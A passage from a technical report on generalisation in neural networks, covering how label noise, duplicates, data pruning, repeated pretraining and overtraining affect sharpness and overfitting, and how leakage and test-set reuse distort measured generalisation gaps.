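N^(−1/(2m+4))

The dimension of the space containing the pieces affects only the constants in the bound. If the pieces are lines, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, whether they lie in 10 dimensions or 500. If the pieces are themselves 10-dimensional (m = 10), it takes about 17 million times as much, so the guarantee is useful only for very simple shapes.

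In a test with 50-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, a network trained on points from a sphere fitted the noise. Its mean squared error against the correct, noiseless outputs was 1.02, about equal to the variance of the noise. A network trained in the same way on points from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Most hidden units in the first network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the second were active on 10–40%. The step size put a similar limit on sharpness in both cases, but only the second network generalised well.

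Real images are somewhere in between. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues used the same rule to label 30,000 MNIST digits and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent soon fitted the Gaussian set perfectly, but the network resisted overfitting the digits for tens of thousands of steps. Its errors were larger on digits near the edge of the data, where a plane can separate an example from nearly all the others.

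### Removing wrong labels

Wrong labels widen the gap in two ways. Errors in the test labels make some correct predictions count as wrong, and memorising errors in the training labels can make the network's predictions worse. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random in both sets, and a network fits every training label. Even if it recognised every test image correctly, it would match only 90% of the test labels, so the gap would be 10 points. The gap is larger if the memorised errors also cause wrong predictions, as in the random-label test by Foret and colleagues. Correcting the training labels removes only this extra gap. The other 10 points remain until someone corrects the test labels too, so cleaning the training set can produce a much better network without closing the measured gap.

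Fan and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect flatness. They added wrongly labelled digits to a set of 6,000 correctly labelled ones and trained networks to fit both. They then measured the volume of each minimum using only the 6,000 correct examples. Adding wrongly labelled digits equal to about 3% of the original set was enough to make the volume noticeably smaller, while adding the same number of correctly labelled digits reduced it much less. On CIFAR-10, a few runs with a small number of wrong labels did not show the effect.

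The flatness account makes the right prediction here, since the minima that generalised worse were also sharper. But extra data shrinks a minimum whether the labels are right or wrong, so a small volume alone is not enough to identify wrong labels. The random-label test by Mason-Williams and colleagues showed that relative flatness is not a clear sign of memorisation either.

### Removing duplicates

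Duplicates make a data set look larger than it is. If document i appears cᵢ times, the average gradient at fixed weights varies as much as it would with

(Σcᵢ)² / Σcᵢ²

independent documents. Take 1,000 different documents and add another 1,000 copies of one of them. The collection now has 2,000 documents, but the formula gives an effective number of only 4. Training on it amounts largely to learning one document by heart.

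This is an extreme example, but web text does contain such repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. After they removed duplicates, their language models reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often, and needed fewer training steps to predict new text equally well or better. Their measurements concerned memorisation and prediction, not sharpness. (Duplicates shared between the training and test sets cause a different problem, because they hide overfitting.)

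### Keeping only some of the examples

Pruning goes further and discards examples that are neither wrong nor duplicated. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that which examples to keep depends on how much data there is. They recommend keeping the hard examples when data is plentiful, because the easy ones mostly repeat what the network has already learned. When data is scarce, they recommend keeping the easy ones, because the network still has to learn the basic pattern. In their theory, an example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the classes, so the argument does not involve the sharpness of the loss.

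Comparing sharpness before and after pruning would be difficult. By Fan and colleagues' power law, a smaller training set tends to give a flatter minimum, whether or not the examples were well chosen. Pruning can also change the class proportions, and in Singh and colleagues' linear networks that alone can change the sharpness.

Instruction tuning trains a language model on sample requests and answers. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the examples beat models trained on all of them in nearly every evaluation. The method selects examples that, when placed in the prompt, make a varied set of difficult tasks much easier for the model. In head-to-head comparisons of answers, it improved the score over full-data training by 21.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and by 26.1% for a Mistral model.

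Using fewer examples is not enough to produce such gains. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares subsets of 1% to 15% of Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Random subsets always gave worse models than the full collection, and choosing the examples whose prompts had the highest loss did not help either. The paper's own method produced subsets that gave better models than the full collection.

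Random selection does much better when the pool is large. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection from pools of millions of examples, and many published methods did worse than choosing at random. A simpler method, which compares a language model's internal representations of the examples, beat random selection even after accounting for its computation. Random selection probably did better than many methods because a random sample from a large, varied pool covers many kinds of request, while a narrow criterion can leave some out.

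The best subset also depends on the test. In the 2026 comparison, one older selection method did better than another on open-ended instructions but worse on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. All these results concern the quality of a model's answers, so they do not show whether selection narrowed the generalisation gap or led to flatter minima.

### Repeating limited text

When there is no more text to add, developers can train on the same text repeatedly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. With the usual settings, a model with 300 million weights eventually overfitted, and its loss on held-out text began to rise. Larger models did not solve the problem, as a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of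 passes for each size.

Much stronger weight decay prevented this. The usual value is 0.1, and these settings worked best when they tuned everything together:

| Weights in the model | Passes through the text | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. This fits Jeffares and van der Schaar's view that suitable regularisation should remove the peak in double descent.

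Averaging the outputs of several models helped more than making one model larger. Three models of 300 million weights beat the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. With a very large number of these models, the estimated limit was 3.34, or 3.27 if each trained for more passes with less weight decay. Models trained this way overfit more individually, but those with different random seeds probably overfit in different ways, so averaging removes some of the errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that averaging larger models could match the usual method with about a fifth of the data.

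Min found that the arrangement of the repeated text also matters. Kim and colleagues had used the same sequences in the same order on every pass. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, shuffling the sequences between passes lowered the best validation loss by 0.034 with batches of 64 sequences and by 0.081 with batches of 512. Recombining the documents into new sequences lowered the loss further. Applying weight decay to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, and sharing them between the model's input and output also lowered it. With all these changes, the best loss was 2.946 with batches of 64 and 3.030 with batches of 512.

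With these changes, the best number of passes through the data also rose, from 20 to 32 for the largest model and from 112 to 240 for one with 153 million weights. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128, probably because they needed less of the regularising noise from small batches. Min inferred this role for noise from training and validation loss curves. Kim and colleagues likewise judged their methods by held-out loss and benchmark scores, so any connection with sharpness is speculative.

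### Starting with part of the data

When data arrive in stages, a network that continues training from an earlier stage can end up worse than a new one trained on all the data. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021), Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment by Ash and Adams. They trained an 18-layer residual network on half of CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, then on the whole set for another 500. Its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on the whole set from new random weights.

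They call this deficit the "generalisation gap", yet another use of the term. When both networks fit the whole training set perfectly, the deficit equals the difference between their generalisation gaps as this report defines them.

The deficit appeared with four different optimisers, and wider or deeper networks did not remove it. With Adam, 5 to 10 epochs on the first half of the data were enough to cause it. The network had not yet fitted that half, so ordinary early stopping would not have prevented the deficit. Final accuracy was worse when the data was added in more stages or when the stages differed more from one another. Changing gradually from the first half to the full set did not remove the deficit. Berariu and colleagues closed the gap only by keeping a few early layers and resetting the later ones to random values, which saved no training time.

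They suggest that sharp minima could explain the deficit. A new network reacts to many irrelevant details, such as backgrounds, which makes its gradients noisy and helps it escape narrow basins. A pretrained network has already learned to ignore these details, so its gradients are less noisy in the second stage and it may settle in a narrower minimum. If so, a larger step size should help by amplifying the remaining noise, and a tenfold increase did reduce the deficit substantially.

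This is weak evidence for the explanation, because larger steps often improve test accuracy in networks without any pretraining. Berariu and colleagues conjecture that the minima are narrower, but they support this with test accuracy rather than curvature. Comparing the sharpness of the two kinds of network on the full training set would test the conjecture more directly.

### Pretraining for longer

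More pretraining text usually gives a better language model, but it can also make the model easier to damage during fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It then performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

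They call this "catastrophic overtraining". It differs from overfitting because the model kept improving on new data until fine-tuning changed its weights. They did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To investigate the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. This test measures a form of sharpness without computing the Hessian, since the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights depends on the Hessian's trace.

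A linear network with two layers shows how learning more can make a model more fragile. It learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also requires larger weights in both layers, and noise in either layer then has more effect on the output. If the noise in each weight has variance γ² and the layers are d × d matrices, this costs 2dγ²s. The net change in the noisy network's loss is

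2dγ²s − s²

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a pattern stronger than 0.5 still helps the noisy network, but learning a weaker one makes it worse. Without noise, learning either kind of pattern helps. With longer training, both networks eventually learn the weak patterns, so the noisy network gets worse while the one without noise keeps improving.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the step size as another cause. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which raises the 2/α limit on sharpness. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in five language models by measuring how much random noise in the weights changed the predictions. In two of the models, the step size had stayed constant for most of training. Their sharpness was steady during that period and rose steeply once the step size began to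 fall. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and do not claim it proves that the smaller steps caused the rise. Step size is also unlikely to fully explain the rise. In Springer and colleagues' small models, it fell to zero by the end of every run, regardless of the number of tokens, but the models trained for longer were still more sensitive.

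Watts and colleagues measured curvature more directly, along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. This curvature rose with the number of pretraining tokens, but more slowly with SAM than with AdamW. SAM's advantage in preventing forgetting also grew with longer pretraining. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not simply a result of SAM slowing training down.

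The choice of fine-tuning data also affects sharpness. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports measurements on OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on different mixtures of mathematics and ordinary web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times as sharp as the loss on other tasks. Including some text like the model's original training data may therefore limit this sharpness.

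## When do preprocessing and data selection hide overfitting?

The generalisation gaps in the previous sections are fair estimates only if the test examples had no influence on the model. Data preparation can easily break this condition because it often happens before anyone splits the data. The result is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the data preparation, the training or the choice of model. Leakage usually makes the measured gap smaller, but the model is just as overfitted.

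### Choosing features before the split

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). Their data set has 50 people in two classes, with 5,000 measurements of each person. The measurements are random numbers unrelated to the classes, so no method can get below 50% error on new people. Suppose a researcher picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the class labels, then estimates the error by cross-validation. This means dividing the people into, say, ten groups called folds, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until each fold has been the test set. The estimated error is about 3%.

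The estimate is wrong because the researcher used all 50 people to choose the features. Among 5,000 random features, the 100 most correlated with the labels have correlations of at least about 0.33 in absolute value by chance, with an average of about 0.37. We can score each person by standardising these features, flipping the sign of those with negative correlations, and adding up all 100. If the classes are equal in size, the score averages about +37 in one class and −37 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 9 in each, so the classes hardly overlap. The same holds for the people in the test fold, because the researcher picked features that matched their labels too, but for new people the score averages zero in both classes.

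The lecture slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* describe the same case with a classifier such as logistic regression and give an estimated error of zero, which fits this arithmetic. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* report an estimated error of 3% for a milder case, with 200 people, 1,000 genes and 20 genes chosen. The 3% may have come from the textbook's example, because the same arithmetic gives roughly 20% for the milder case, which is still far too low.

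The correct order is:

1. Divide the people into folds.
2. Set one fold aside, and choose the features using only the other folds.
3. Train the classifier on those other folds, using the chosen features.
4. Measure its error on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every fold, choosing the features afresh each time, and average the errors.

This gives an estimate close to 50%. With 100 features and only 50 people, a linear classifier can fit every training label, so the true generalisation gap is 50 points. The wrong order makes the gap look like 3 points or less, although the classifier is no better than chance in either case. Any other choice that depends on the data, such as regularisation strength, belongs inside the loop for the same reason.

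### Transformations that ignore the labels

Choosing features by their correlation with the labels is an obvious way to leak the labels. Standardising the inputs or dropping features that barely vary uses no labels, and many people consider this safe to do on all the data at once. Hastie and colleagues, for example, write that one may keep the 1,000 highest-variance features before starting cross-validation, because this gives the features no "unfair advantage".

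Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that such steps can still bias the estimate, and in either direction. One of their examples groups rare categories together, as a shop might do with towns that appear only once in its records. Suppose there are C equally common categories, and every example in a category has the same correct output. The outputs of different categories vary around zero with variance 1. The model predicts a category's output if the category appears at least twice in the whole data set, and predicts zero if it is rare. With n training examples and one held-out example, the expected squared errors are

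held-out example: (1 − 1/C)ⁿ

new example: (1 − 1/C)ⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

The estimated and true errors differ because the held-out example has already added one to the count of its own category. Its category is therefore rare only if it never appears in the training set, whereas a new example's category is also rare if it appears just once in the existing data. With 20 categories and 20 training examples, the estimated error is 0.36, half the true error of 0.72.

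In Moscovich and Rosset's simulations, selecting features by variance had the opposite effect, making the estimated error too high. In the simplest version, a regression uses only the feature with the largest sum of squares over the training examples and a single held-out example. Because the held-out example helps determine which feature is chosen, its value for that feature tends to be unusually large. This value multiplies any error in the fitted weight, so the prediction misses by more than it would on an ordinary new example. Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias disappears as the number of training examples grows, but that with a fixed number of examples it grows in proportion to the number of features. In one simulation with 100 features and 20 to 25 training examples, the true error was lower than that of always predicting zero but the estimated error was higher, so a researcher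 relying on the estimate would have rejected a useful model.

Selecting by variance gave the features no unfair advantage in these tests, as Hastie and colleagues said, but they were wrong to conclude that this makes the estimate sound. In the example with rare categories, changing the amount of noise or the size of the validation set can reverse the direction of the bias.

No general theorem can guarantee that the bias becomes small with enough data. Moscovich and Rosset construct a transformation that leaves every input in the data set alone and replaces all other inputs with a single fixed value. Cross-validation cannot detect any harm, but on new data the model gives the same prediction every time. Nobody would use this transformation on purpose. For ordinary ones such as standardising, the bias should vanish as the data grow, and for large image collections it is probably negligible.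 Including the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when computing the average of a pixel, along with the 50,000 training images, typically moves that average by about 0.2% of the pixel's standard deviation. (Whitening with fewer examples than features is an exception, since including the test images can reduce accuracy to chance.)

The practice is common where data are scarcer. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers published in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation to test predictions. In seven of them, the researchers had transformed the whole data set before cross-validation, and in three of those seven they had filtered categories by how often they occurred, much as in the example above. The effect on the published results is unknown. Researchers can avoid the problem with little extra work by computing the means, variances or category counts from the training folds alone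 and applying them unchanged to the test fold.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Oversampling means repeating examples of a rare class so that a model does not ignore it. If researchers oversample before splitting the data, copies of the same example end up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose a study has 900 healthy people and 100 ill ones, and its measurements are unrelated to the illness. A researcher includes every ill person nine times to balance the classes, then sets aside a random fifth of the records as a test set. The classifier gives each test record the label of the most similar training record.

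| Test records | Most similar training record | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | Almost always a copy of the same person | About 100% |
| Healthy | Some other person, usually healthy | About 88% |

The measured accuracy is about 94%. On new people, the classifier would recognise about 12% of the ill and 88% of the healthy, an average of 50%, the same as guessing. Splitting the data first and oversampling only the training records would have revealed this.

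Augmenting data before splitting it can hide overfitting, because a mirrored photograph in the test set may have its original in the training set. The same problem arises without augmentation when a data set contains several scans of one patient and the split separates them. Keeping everything derived from one photograph or one patient on the same side of the split prevents this.

Sometimes the copies are already in the data. The people who built CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took the images from Tiny Images, a pool of about 80 million small pictures collected from the web, and the same photograph can appear there more than once with different cropping or colours. To find such cases, Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a network on each data set and used its features to find the most similar training image for every test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting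 with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that were clearly different. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images and tested six kinds of network again. These are the results for the 110-layer ResNet-110:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Error on those images | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error on the full test set | 5.26% | 26.05% |
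| Error after replacing the duplicates | 5.77% | 29.24% |

(The headline figures of 3.3% and 10% duplicates also include images that match another image within the test set.)

The network had evidently memorised the duplicated photographs. Replacing the duplicates raised the six networks' error by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two of them swapped places on CIFAR-10.

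Removing duplicates accounts for only part of the increase. Deleting the 286 duplicated images from the CIFAR-10 test set raises ResNet-110's error from 5.26% to about 5.4%, while replacing them raises it to 5.77%. The rest of the increase must come from the replacement images, whose error rate works out at about 16%, three times that of the images that stayed. On CIFAR-100, deleting the duplicates accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.2 points. Barz and Denzler took care to choose replacements of the same kind, but these were evidently harder to classify.

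For networks that fit their training data perfectly, we can estimate how much duplicates distort the generalisation gap. If a share c of the test examples also appear in the training set, and the network does as well on them as on the rest of its training data, then

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap

For CIFAR-10, where c is 2.9%, a measured gap of 28 points corresponds to a true gap of about 29. For CIFAR-100, where c is 8.9%, a measured gap of 36 points corresponds to a true gap of nearly 40. These corrections are too small to change the outcome of comparisons between networks trained on the same images, including most comparisons of sharp and flat minima.

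The risk grows when researchers add training data from the pool that the test images came from. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) used Tiny Images as extra training data, after removing 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images. Each test set has 10,000 images, so some must have had several copies. The count depends heavily on the definition of a near-duplicate, and under a looser definition the pool would contain nearly 14 million.

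Overlap between pretraining and test images does not always matter, though. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which pretrains image networks on very large collections and then fine-tunes them on smaller ones, removed fewer than 50,000 near-duplicates of test images from a pretraining set of about 300 million. Leaving the duplicates in the pretraining set and deleting them from the test sets instead barely changed accuracy. One likely reason is that the pretraining labels differed from the test labels, so memorising an image would not by itself give the right answer.

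### How common is leakage?

Scientists in many fields use machine learning to make predictions, often with far fewer examples than CIFAR-10 has. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 reviews of this research from 17 fields, which together found errors affecting 329 papers. The 11 reviews that reported how many papers they examined found problems in 297 of 487, including all 62 in radiology and all 30 in computer security. These shares do not estimate how often leakage occurs in science generally, because reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble and the reviews also covered some other problems.

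The survey does not give a typical size for the effect either, but Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field in detail. Several papers on predicting civil wars had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. Every one of those claims failed because of leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. A more flexible model can exploit leaked information more fully, so leakage may favour the models that overfit most. Because none of the errors was visible from reading the papers, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a standard sheet explaining why their test data are independent of the training data.

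### Using one test set many times

A test set can also lose its independence gradually. Thousands of researchers have tested networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and kept the ideas that scored well. If someone tests 100 networks, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 10,000 images, the best score will be about 0.75 percentage points too high on average. With 1,000 networks, it will be about 1 percentage point too high. These figures assume that the networks make independent errors, but real networks tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect.

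Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to check directly whether models had been adapted to the old ones. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, about as much as it did for the weaker CIFAR-10 networks. This drop is too large to be due to chance. The remaining explanations are adaptation to the old test images and a difference between the sources of the old and new images.

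To separate these two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many networks from about a decade of research. If researchers had been fitting the old test images, the later networks should have lost more of their advantage on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the advantage grew. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was approximately

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

An improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images therefore corresponds to one from about 79% to 88% on the new images. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11. A slope above 1 is partly to be expected from a harder test, because scores close to 100% have little room to differ, so it could hide some adaptation to the old test set. But the results are hard to reconcile with years of progress consisting mainly of overfitting the test set. Recht and colleagues can't rule out a loss of accuracy that is roughly the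 same for all networks.

Was the new ImageNet test harder? The answer turns on how its makers chose the images. For every candidate photograph, at least ten online workers judged whether it showed the object in question, and the share who said yes is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all of them correctly labelled:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
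|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points. The first set, which showed the large drop, seemed the fairest because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. They compare it to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and match the trick coins, but about half of those fair coins will land tails on the next flip. Similarly, ten workers give only a rough measurement of how recognisable a photograph is. The raw candidates were less recognisable on average than the original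 test images, which had already been through a selection, so a candidate that scored as well as an original image had probably been lucky and was actually harder to recognise.

In their simplified model, the matched set is a mixture. A share

n/(n + a + b)

of it resembles the original test set and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of workers per image and a and b describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. With ten workers and a and b both equal to 2, 29% of the matched set would be no better than unfiltered. More workers would reduce this share but never remove it completely.

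They then showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. If the correction is right, that remainder probably includes any constant loss from reusing the test set, as well as the effect of every other difference between the two sets. Their analysis concerns ImageNet, so the drop on CIFAR-10 needs a separate explanation. Recht and colleagues had kept both new test sets small in case the original collectors had left mainly harder images behind. If they had, that could also explain why the replacements chosen by Barz and Denzler were difficult.

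### Test questions in language-model training data

Language models face the same problem as CIFAR, on a larger scale. Developers train them on text from the web, where benchmark questions are often available along with their answers. If a share c of the questions has leaked, the measured accuracy is

clean accuracy + c × (accuracy on leaked questions − clean accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly and 95% of leaked ones (again, the figures are invented). If a fifth of the benchmark has leaked, the model will score 67%. The 7 extra points come from memorisation, and they narrow the apparent gap between familiar and new questions by a fifth.

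The stable rankings on CIFAR and ImageNet are less reassuring for language models. Most of the networks in those comparisons had trained on the same images, so duplicates helped them all in much the same way. Language-model developers collect and filter their text separately, so c can differ between models, and a model can outscore a better one because more of the test was in its training data. With the figures above, a model that answers 64% of unseen questions correctly and was trained on none of the benchmark would come second.

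Measuring c is difficult. A search for word-for-word matches misses paraphrased or translated questions, just as a search for identical pixels misses a cropped photograph. A match may also be harmless, as the duplicates in *Big Transfer (BiT)* were, if the text contains the question without its answer. Another method is to compare scores on questions that appear in the training text with scores on those that don't, but the scores may differ because widely copied questions are easier.

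Writing new questions after the training data were collected avoids the search. But a lower score on the new questions proves memorisation only if they are as hard as the old ones, and the ImageNet case shows that even a careful attempt to match difficulty can easily go wrong. Testing several models helps, especially if the training text for some of them predates the old benchmark. If those models lose as much accuracy as the others, the new questions are probably harder. Leakage is the more likely cause if accuracy falls only for models whose training text could have included the old questions.
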